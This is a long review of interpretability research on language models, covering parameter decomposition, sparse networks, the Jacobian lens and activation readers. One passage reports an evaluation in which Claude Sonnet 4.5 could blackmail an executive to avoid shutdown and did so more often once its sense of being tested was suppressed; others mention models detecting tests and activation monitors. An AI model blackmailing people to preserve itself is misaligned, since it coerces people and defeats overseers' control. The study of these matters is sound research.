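A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the probability of the correct next word falls by about a fifth on average. This is a fairly good approximation for a description that uses 2% of the parts at a time. The decomposition looks worse in the last column, because most of the computation in training goes into small late improvements, and the decomposition loses many of them.

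Results were worse when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging removals. The search could change only subcomponents that were supposed to be wholly or partly unnecessary. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, with 0 meaning no change. The change was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

They want a more robust decomposition but think complete robustness is too much to expect, and they do not know how much is enough. Each unused part leaves a small disturbance, and these normally cancel out. A thorough search can keep the disturbances that push in one direction and remove the rest, so they add up. In Simon's terms, the parts look nearly separable under random damage, but their many weak interactions can ruin the output when they line up.

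### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their decomposition with transcoders that replaced all four layers of neurons. For the same number of active parts, the decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way. But the comparison was uneven, because the decomposition had learned to match the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to match the outputs of layers of neurons.

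Training the transcoders on the final predictions too removed the decomposition's advantage. One set raised the loss by only 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition. However, these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 3 when they received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders. The decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. This supports the original complaint, since a transcoder can match a model's output well without computing it the same way.

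The decomposition also avoided feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of the main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

Although the number of parts was stable, the parts themselves changed when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. The best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, and their read and write directions, taken separately, scored around 0.5. Ordinary transcoders were more consistent, scoring 0.81 for the single-layer kind and 0.61 for the cross-layer kind. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. If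 so, the general finding that few subcomponents are needed at a time is more secure than the discovery of any particular subcomponent.

### "The princess lost her crown"

Many of the subcomponents have recognizable functions, and in attention layers they usually span several heads. One pair in the second layer directs attention to recent words. Removing one of the two sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. Whole heads, the parts in Wang and colleagues' circuit, would have been the wrong units for describing this behavior.

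Another subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only if a word like "it" or "there" came earlier. Its contribution depends on a different subcomponent that detects the earlier word, so a label based on the verbs alone would be incomplete.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". One route carries information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and another uses the verb to predict a pronoun. Removing a subcomponent at the end of the first route changed the model's top prediction to "his".

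A graph of six subcomponents contained both routes and gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the original model. But when the researchers searched for other subcomponents whose removal would lower this probability, it fell below 0.0005. A graph built to withstand such removals needed 150 subcomponents, and it gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of search. The smaller graph produced the answer but left routes to other answers open. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have this weakness because researchers chose the circuits' parts without such a search.

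The model's handling of brackets can be used to check whether the effects of removing subcomponents add up. After "< u , v", the original model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowers it to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The separate losses, 0.389 and 0.304, sum to 0.693, which is more than the original probability, so they could not have been additive on this scale. The negative interaction in probabilities (0.501 − 0.389 − 0.304 = −0.192) therefore does not by itself show that the two subcomponents are successive steps in a chain.

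Odds are a better measure here, because a language model turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities. Removing the first subcomponent divides the odds of ">" by 6.4, removing the second divides them by 3.8, and removing both divides them by 25. The combined effect is close to the product of the separate effects (6.4 × 3.8 is about 24), so the two subcomponents contribute almost independently, even though the graph also contains a path from one to the other.

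Parameter components should also make a model easier to edit. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" because few tasks have such specialized subcomponents.

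Their graphs also don't fully explain the computation. A link shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one input, but not the rule that relates them, so nobody could run the graph in place of the model. The researchers also lack a general measure of how simple a component is, and have yet to apply the method to a large model.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build separable parts into a network from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

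They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

The circuit for closing strings is a complex localization small enough to draw in full, with 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals, one indicating that a quotation mark is present and one giving its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

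Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and the complete model made these errors. This supports their explanation more strongly than a good score on the original task would, because they used it to predict a failure on new inputs.

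Even these parts are not fully isolated. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining ones can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

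Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

### Parts found and parts built

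The sparse models show that a transformer can perform simple tasks with largely separable parts if training forces it to. They provide less evidence about ordinary networks. The 16-fold difference in circuit size could mean that ordinary networks lack separable parts or that their parts lie along directions that span multiple neurons, since a circuit made of neurons would be large in both cases.

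Gao and colleagues offer more direct evidence. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models average over brackets too, although other methods of counting might fail in the same way. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one and learned translations between their activations. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. The translation experiments show that the two models share some controllable information, but not that they process it through the same parts.

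Parameter decomposition is more informative on this point because it starts with an ordinary network and does not assume that the parts are neurons. It assumes that the network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a network could not be decomposed otherwise. The assumption would have visibly failed if matching the model's predictions had required most of the subcomponents on every input. Instead, 2% of them gave a fair approximation, which is evidence of real division of labor in a small language model, although the boundaries between the parts are uncertain because results differed between runs.

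The strictness of the test also affects how separable a network appears. Bushnaq and colleagues needed 158 subcomponents to explain the closing angle bracket when they searched for damaging removals, but only 14 when they did not. Gao and colleagues tested their much smaller circuits by fixing the other nodes at their average values, and they say full confidence would require a stricter test.

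## Shared workspaces and text readings of internal states

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with a theory of how a whole system is organized, whereas the methods described so far begin with a proposal about what a network's parts are. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialized processors working in parallel, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. People can report the information in the workspace and reason with it, but they can't do this with the rest. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, taking no position on whether the models have experiences.

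### The Jacobian lens

They first needed to know which internal states a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the running vector at one layer affects the final vector. Mathematicians call a table of such slopes a Jacobian. The researchers computed these slopes on a thousand texts, for the position of the change and all later positions, and averaged them:

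J(L) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(L)

scores = U × norm(J(L) × h(L))

Here *h(L)* is the running vector at layer *L*, norm is the model's usual adjustment for vector length, and *U* is the table the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores. The lens replaces all the layers after *L* with one fixed table. It outputs a ranked list of the words and word fragments that the state tends to make the model say, now or later.

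The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose pushing along some direction changes the score of "spider" with a slope of 6 in one text and −6 in another. The average is zero, so the lens doesn't associate that direction with "spider". If the slopes were 2, 4 and 3 in three texts, the average would be 3 and the lens would make the association. An older tool, the logit lens, applies *U* directly to the middle layers. It works nearly as well in late layers but often gives unreadable results in earlier ones.

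Each word or fragment has one direction per layer, and typically about 25 of these directions are active above chance at any position. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the set of vectors that can be made by adding a few of these directions together. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the activations. The readings are meaningful only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. After that, they mostly show the word the model is about to write.

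### What the swaps changed

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers the lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers exchanged the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model answered "6". On 50 questions of this kind, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fits the substituted concept in 70% of trials after the swap.

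Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer, and that the "spider" direction doesn't merely contain some of the answer.

The same direction can also affect answers to several different questions. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" one changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 relations involving countries, months, animals or numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

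A concept might be represented both inside and outside the J-space, so Gurnee and colleagues compared the two. They estimated each hidden concept's direction without the lens, from average activations on prompts that imply the concept. The J-space part made up roughly 10–15% of this direction's variance, yet swapping it alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space part at its normal value, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

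Other swaps changed what the model reported about a text without changing how it continued the text.

| What the researchers swapped | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Spanish" for "French", after a Spanish passage | The language the model named, the author it suggested, its word for "hello" | It continued in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence |
| Numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, in a passage with lines of fixed length | The length it stated (from 46 to 65) and the first letter of that number (from F to S) | Where it ended the line |

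The first experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers swapped the language only across the words of the question. They left the passage unaltered, and the model could have continued it from there. In the second experiment, they made the swap at every position, but no number words appeared in the readings when the model was only continuing the text. The model still ended its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of the length in some other form.

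Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. This is only half of a double dissociation, so the two-step questions might be more fragile. However, under this ablation the model solved math problems much better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The use of written text in place of an internal store can explain that difference, while the difficulty of the problems can't.

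### Replications and objections

Anthropic published three invited responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the multilingual results replicated. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because the model is weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the directions for pairs like France and Paris are related in a simple way. The replication therefore supports the existence of a store for intermediate results more than the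 paper's detailed account of it.

Another response, by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, separates three increasingly strong claims. The first is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. The second is that these form one connected stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The third is that the stream connects specialized modules, as in global workspace theory. Butlin and colleagues consider the first well supported, the second uncertain and the third undemonstrated. They point out that a lens built to find directions with large effects on later words would tend to find influential directions even if each worked through a separate mechanism.

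This objection applies most strongly to the experiments on verbal report, because the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. The effects on silent reasoning follow less directly from that selection. Gurnee and colleagues also found some evidence of a shared mechanism. They identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that copy J-space directions most strongly and accurately. With these heads removed, the model reported a concept that the researchers had planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing random heads did not lower the rate. Butlin and colleagues reply that each of these heads may carry only fragments of the J-space.

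The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, are more favorable to the comparison but note two differences. In their theory, dedicated neurons with long connections form the workspace, whereas the J-space is a set of directions across ordinary neurons that also carry other content. Recurrent loops sustain the brain's workspace, and a transformer has none within a single run. They suggest that the sequence of layers may partly replace these loops.

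The lens also depends on the model's vocabulary. It can show "prompt" and "injection" separately, but it has no single entry for "prompt injection". Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese entries for whole phrases, and Nanda and two collaborators found that entries for phrases such as "what does it mean" became active on ambiguous sentences. When they pushed against the corresponding directions, the model missed puns more often. An English vocabulary lacks single entries for such phrases, so a lens on an English-based model could overlook a similar state.

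Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy slopes that corrupt the lens's average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a table for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, which makes it more reliable at identifying intermediate steps. Since changing the lens changed its readings, the J-space is best regarded as an approximation to whatever shared store the model has, and its measured size and limits may change as the lens improves.

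### One function in one place, or an account of organization

The experiments support a narrow localization, in which the J-space is a set of directions that makes intermediate results available to many later computations. The J-space contains "spider" when the model needs it, but other parts of the network have to infer the spider from the web and look up how many legs it has. "Flexible reasoning happens in the J-space" would therefore be a poor direct localization.

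That function is unusual because it consists of connecting other parts. The closest comparison in Bechtel and Richardson's cases is ATP, which links metabolic steps that release energy to steps that consume it. Naming ATP explained little until biochemists knew which reactions made it and which used it. Most of the corresponding steps for the J-space are still unknown. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism by which a representation enters it.

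Some of the results fit an integrated system. Whether a line's length enters the J-space depends on what the question requires, so the organization of the whole task affects where the information goes. Words and topics also appear to compete for a place there. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at once, and a change of topic quickly displaced the previous one. But these effects pass forward through the layers, and the experiments don't show later parts correcting earlier ones within a run. The workspace is a partial account of organization because it covers a well-tested connecting part but few of the parts it connects.

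### Readers trained to describe activations

The lens produces a list of words without saying how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. Other tools describe an activation vector in sentences. Gurnee and colleagues mention two that require training:

- A question-answering oracle is a language model that receives an activation vector and a question about it. Researchers train it on examples with known answers, then test it on new ones.
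- A natural-language autoencoder has two halves. One writes a description of the vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

The natural-language autoencoder is like a sparse autoencoder that uses text instead of a list of features. Text can express relations and concepts that no single word names, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that these autoencoders carry an additional risk of confabulation, meaning they may produce descriptions with no basis in the activations. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh makes the same objection to using them as monitors.

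Confabulation can be hard to notice because the reader is itself a language model and can make sensible inferences of its own. If a vector contains "spider" and "legs", the reader may write that the model is thinking of the number eight, when the model might not have reached that step yet. Training an oracle on known answers could even reward this mistake if the answer in the training data was "eight".

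Rebuilding the vector from its description is a useful check, but a description can pass it and still be incomplete or misleading. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance of the activations but most of the effect on two-step answers, so a description could allow a nearly perfect reconstruction and still omit the content that determines what the model does. It could also include a false sentence without making the reconstruction worse, if the half that rebuilds the vector has learned to ignore such sentences. The two halves might also come to use some words as a private code, which would keep the reconstruction accurate but mislead a person reading the description.

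Agreement between methods helps only if their errors are independent. Nanda is somewhat reassured when the Jacobian lens and natural-language autoencoders both indicate that a model suspects it is being tested. But he expects their readings to be correlated anyway, because both rely on the structure of the model's word vectors.

A stronger check is to change the described content and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the lens in a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The readings included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but points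 to a confound: the removal also makes the model less likely to write such words, and writing that a scenario is fake influences what the model does next.

Even an accurate reading doesn't identify a mechanism. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings while the model continued the Spanish passage, but swapping it did not change the language of the continuation. A text reader that reported "the passage is in Spanish" would have described the content correctly without showing how the model used it. Text readings used in this way most resemble the outcome Bechtel and Richardson describe as settling for descriptions.

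### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should have expected mechanistic explanations to fail. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections and produce behavior that a few components would not. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. They write that it is only an assumption that a model's reasoning consists of steps people can understand.

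Their second argument is that a large model's terabytes of weights can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to use without losing something. If a short explanation captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far simpler. The explanation will leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the returns from mechanistic interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". They cite, for example, a study in which researchers spent months finding a group of components for one task in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

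In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the computer scientist Christopher Potts answers a similar complaint, that the research is useless, with a list of practical gains. One is that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. But a discovery can be useful without showing that networks can be divided into parts. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* accepts that superposition and the errors of current tools prevent very confident conclusions, but it recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

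The compression argument is convincing against a complete explanation that fits on a page. It is weaker against a long explanation whose sections can be read separately. Biochemists have this kind of explanation for the cell, and near decomposability would allow one. Parameter decomposition gives some support to the point about unusual cases, because keeping only the important parts lost many of the small improvements the model gained late in training.

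The comparison with weather doesn't rule out parts either. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but they explain storms by fronts and air masses, which are higher-level parts. Representation engineering, the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott propose, is similar. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Such a pattern can still be a part with a function, so the proposal is closer to choosing different parts than to explaining models without localized functions.

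They also argue that the organization must matter more than the components, because models often keep their overall behavior when researchers remove entire layers. The compensation among attention heads supports the claim that behavior often survives such removals. But researchers discovered how the heads compensate by measuring individual heads before and after a removal, so they were still studying the components when they studied the organization.

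### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability." *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes an approach that starts from problems in making advanced AI safe, favors those where the team has an advantage, and measures progress on test tasks that stand in for the real problem. Earlier that year, the team had found that simple probes beat classifiers built on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example is Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized when it was being tested, which needed only a simple difference between activations.

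Nanda had also become more pessimistic about the original goal. In the introduction to an interview with him, Rob Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead because the technical and practical barriers are too great. Yogesh calls the pragmatic approach an unstable compromise and argues that researchers should "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

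Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

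Most of Lindsey's other reasons concern urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of that reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These would be good reasons to quickly build tools that describe internal states in text, even if networks divided neatly into parts and a complete account were just slow to produce.

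Only one of the reasons, the difficulty of a complete account, bears on what networks are like. The parts may depend on one another too heavily to be studied separately, the tools may still be picking out the wrong parts, or there may be too many parts to describe in the time available. The decisions of two laboratories don't show which explanation is correct, and they don't amount to rejecting mechanism as Flourens or the vitalists did. Lindsey's team still does basic research on model cognition at several levels of abstraction, and the workspace experiments test causes at a higher level.

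## How closely the order of events matches the three stages

The table lists the seven cases in the order they began. The interaction column gives the researchers' own account of how the parts affect one another.

| Case | Dates | Part | Function assigned | Interaction | Failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early networks | 2011–2021 | Neuron | Detecting cats, judging sentiment, detecting curves | None at first, then a one-way sequence | Many neurons respond to unrelated things | Replace neurons with directions |
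| Language-model circuits | 2022–2026 | Attention head | Finding a repeated name, excluding it, copying the other name | A sequence with backups | Removing the main heads hardly changes the answer | Keep the heads and work out how they compensate |
| Superposition | 2022–2026 | Direction in a small artificial network | Storing one feature | Interference where directions overlap | Nobody knows the true features of a real model | Search for directions in real models |
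| Sparse autoencoders | 2023–2026 | Learned direction | Recognizing one subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge | None | Features split, absorb one another and vary between runs | Train differently, or turn to planes, curved shapes or weights |
| Attribution graphs | 2025–2026 | Feature that stands in for neurons | One step, such as "Texas" | A branching sequence on one input | Fixed attention hides some interactions | Trace attention too |
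| Parameter decomposition | 2025–2026 | Component of the weights | One step of the computation | A branching sequence with many weak interactions | Different runs find different components | None yet |
| Shared workspace | 2026 | Set of directions | Making intermediate results available | One store that many later steps read | Most of the steps around the store are unknown | Improve the lens |

### Down the dates

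The field followed Bechtel and Richardson's path only at first. The early entries in the interaction column go from none (labels for neurons) to a sequence (curve circuits) to mutual dependence (backup heads that compensate for one another). But in 2023 researchers used autoencoders to produce lists of labeled units again, and in 2025 the attribution graphs returned to sequences. They had found the backup heads before they had labels for most features.

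Direct localization is also hard to find at the beginning. The clearest example, the sentiment neuron, dates from 2017 and covers only one ability. The proposal that the middle layers store facts is nearly as clear an example, but it dates from 2022, after the curve circuits.

Some researchers had started from a network's organization almost two decades before the cat neuron was found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites research from 1992 and 1996 that sorted the internal activity of a recurrent network into a set of states. The research then described the network as a finite-state automaton, which is a list of states with rules for which one follows on each input. This account covers the behavior of the whole network without assigning a task to any neuron.

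The order of dates is weak evidence in any case, because interpretability researchers changed what they were explaining, from sentiment to curves to names, whereas biochemists were explaining fermentation throughout.

### Within each kind of part

A clearer pattern appears when the cases are grouped by the kind of part.

| Part | Labels for single units | Sequences of parts | Dependence between parts |
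|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2011–2017 | 2020–2021 | Little evidence |
| Attention heads | By 2022 | 2022 | 2022–2026 |
| Directions | 2023–2024 | 2025 | Some, through attention, in 2025 |
| Components of the weights | 2025–2026 | 2026 | Many weak interactions, in 2026 |

For each kind of part, researchers first labeled single units and then traced a sequence of them. The interval between these steps shrank from about nine years for neurons to two for directions and one for components of the weights. For the weight components, the labels and graphs for a language model appeared in the same paper. This suggests that researchers kept their methods for building circuits when they changed the parts, so they did not have to start over completely. But the field also gained people and computing power over these years, and three intervals are too few to separate the two explanations.

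The shared workspace doesn't fit this pattern, because its researchers started from a theory of organization.

### The case for retracing

The research on attention heads in GPT-2 small retraces the history of fermentation most closely. From 2022 to 2026, researchers revised their account of the circuit while keeping the task, the network and the kind of part the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this circuit among the field's strongest evidence, though it describes such tasks as relatively narrow. However, the first stage is missing, because the research did not begin with a claim that one head performs the whole task.

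Hu and colleagues claim more broadly that research on vision networks "has followed a remarkably similar historical path" to neuroscience. Neuroscientists first tried to explain object recognition by single cells that respond to, say, a face. They then studied the joint activity of many cells, and later how that activity changes over time. Researchers on vision networks also began by labeling single neurons, then found that a neuron's selectivity is a poor indicator of its importance.

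This parallel is weaker evidence for retracing than it seems. The neuroscientists moved from cells to populations to changes over time, and with each move they changed their unit of explanation. Their path therefore fits the idea of repeated restarts at least as well as it fits retracing.

The two histories aren't independent either. Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that interpretability took nearly all of its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of neural networks as models of the mind. For example, in 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were already looking for the images that most excite a cell. Bechtel and Richardson attribute the common path to the way people think. Similar paths in sciences that developed independently would support that explanation, but if one science borrowed its methods from the other,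 the borrowing may explain the similarity.

From this history Hu and colleagues derive five principles, along with a general warning that every result depends on how researchers measure:

1. **Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis.** A method that gives good results for neurons does not show that neurons are the right units.
2. **Separate the information a network represents from the information it uses.** A researcher may be able to read something from the activations that the network ignores.
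3. **Separate showing that a part matters from showing what it does.** In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage the birds recover. The immediate effect comes partly from disturbing other circuits.
4. **Separate the roles of the parts from their organization.** Researchers also need to find out how those roles depend on one another.
5. **Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the choice of part.** Some circuits keep roughly the same algorithm across model sizes even when different components carry it out.

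An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. Before a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a region in the motor cortex are active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The two sides are therefore partly redundant, and each can restore the other's activity.

The principles go from parts to roles to organization, much as the three stages do. But Hu and colleagues say that a study need not follow them in order, and the fifth principle leads back to the first. They consider changing the parts a normal outcome of careful research.

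### The case for repeated restarts

Sharkey gives the fullest account of the history as a series of restarts. He adapts Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists work within a shared set of concepts and methods until unsolved problems cause a crisis. He sees two smaller cycles of this kind within interpretability and calls them waves.

The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021 and ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022 with research on superposition and turned to learned directions. Sharkey thinks it entered a crisis around 2025, when problems such as splitting and absorption had accumulated and Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with autoencoders. He suggests that parameter decomposition could supply some elements of a third wave, but says it is not one yet.

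His description of what counted as a contribution is the best evidence that researchers started again from single labeled units. In the first wave, showing that a network contained interpretable structure was enough, because many people doubted that it did. In the second wave, researchers again published work showing that individual units, now directions, had recognizable meanings.

Sharkey's career fits this account. He co-wrote one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders and later worked on parameter decomposition to solve the problems that autoencoders had left unsolved. This also gives him a stake in the view that the second wave is in trouble.

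The number of times the field has restarted depends on how different a new kind of part must be from the old one to count as a restart. In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai took a passage arguing for parameter decomposition and changed its references to parameters into references to activations. The argument still seemed to work, and Shai concluded that the new method looks much like the old one. Sharkey answered that the new method keeps most of the second wave's ideas but differs in important ways. If Shai is right, the field has restarted only once, when it replaced neurons with directions.

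Bechtel and Richardson's null hypothesis is a reason to look for an outside influence wherever a field leaves the common path, and neuroscience is a plausible one here. According to Sharkey, neuroscientists may have observed neurons with mixed responses as early as 1998, and they had used sparse coding, the method behind sparse autoencoders, since 1996. When single neurons failed as units of explanation, interpretability researchers therefore already had a tool for finding other units. The biochemists of 1906 had no comparable tool for replacing enzymes with a different kind of unit.

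Attention heads are the main exception to the restart reading. Researchers described the circuit for names in 2022, the year Sharkey's second wave began, and they kept heads in their analysis when they responded to the circuit's failures.

### The case for stages that coexist

The stages may also be different kinds of research that go on at the same time. In 2022, one group traced a sequence of heads, another located facts in a range of layers and a third studied overlapping directions in toy networks. In 2026, researchers were still publishing on neurons, heads, directions and weights. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), one of the field's working assumptions is that features and circuits can be localized in particular components, so integration has not replaced localization.

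Different groups work in different ways. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) traces mechanistic interpretability to research on vision models and describes a dispute with language-processing researchers, some of whom thought the newcomers overlooked the field's established methods. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe several research programs side by side. One works upward from circuits, another studies how networks develop during training, and a third works downward from patterns that represent whole concepts.

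He and colleagues relate such programs to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, follows a procedure such as carrying the one, and is made of particular hardware. Research at one level doesn't replace research at another. If researchers study directions and circuits to answer different questions in this way, it is a mistake to treat one as a later stage of the other.

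Two philosophical accounts also fit this reading. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) say that researchers repeat decomposition, localization and recomposition (putting the parts back together) as they refine their hypotheses. They use the curve circuit as an example and count the hand-built version as recomposition. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) applies the same scheme to the curve circuit and an early autoencoder, and treats the change from neurons to features as a search for better units within one strategy.

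Both accounts draw on Bechtel and Richardson, but they describe the order of steps within an investigation, and neither claims that the field has passed through the three stages. Rabiza also warns that large networks may resemble systems that can't be decomposed, and suggests that explanations based on the overall pattern of connections could then work better. That suggestion resembles the departure from localization in chapter 9 of *Discovering Complexity*.

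Coexistence describes any single year well, but it doesn't explain why researchers took up new parts when they did. They turned to directions because neurons had failed, and to weights partly because directions had failed too. The groups also overlapped. Chris Olah, for instance, worked on both the curve circuits and the early autoencoders. Repeated restarts are therefore the better description of the move from neurons to directions to weights, while retracing fits the work on attention heads.

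### Feedback in a network without loops

How far any of this research reached the third stage depends on the definition of an integrated system. In his 1997 paper, Bechtel ties the third stage to feedback, in which later steps act on earlier ones. In the book, Bechtel and Richardson use a broader criterion, which is that a system's organization has to be "significantly involved" in determining what the parts do. Feedback is only one example.

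A standard transformer has no feedback within a single run. Its upper layers can affect its lower ones only through the text it writes. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that, with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, each chosen fragment carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits.

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) give an example of an error this one-way flow can cause. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. The model answered a question about shoes as if the place were a river bank, then answered that it very likely had an ATM. A 2025 study found that a different model resolved "bank" to the river meaning only in its deeper layers. The early layers can't use that result when they process later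 words. Newer models make this mistake less often, but they have the same limit.

The missing feedback also matters for some two-step questions, which a model can get wrong because it computes the intermediate answer too late for the remaining layers to use. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of such failures.

But the absence of loops in the wiring does not settle the matter. A recurrent network can be redrawn as a network without loops by making a copy of every part for each step. If A and B act on each other, the redrawn network has a chain:

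A₁ → B₂ → A₃

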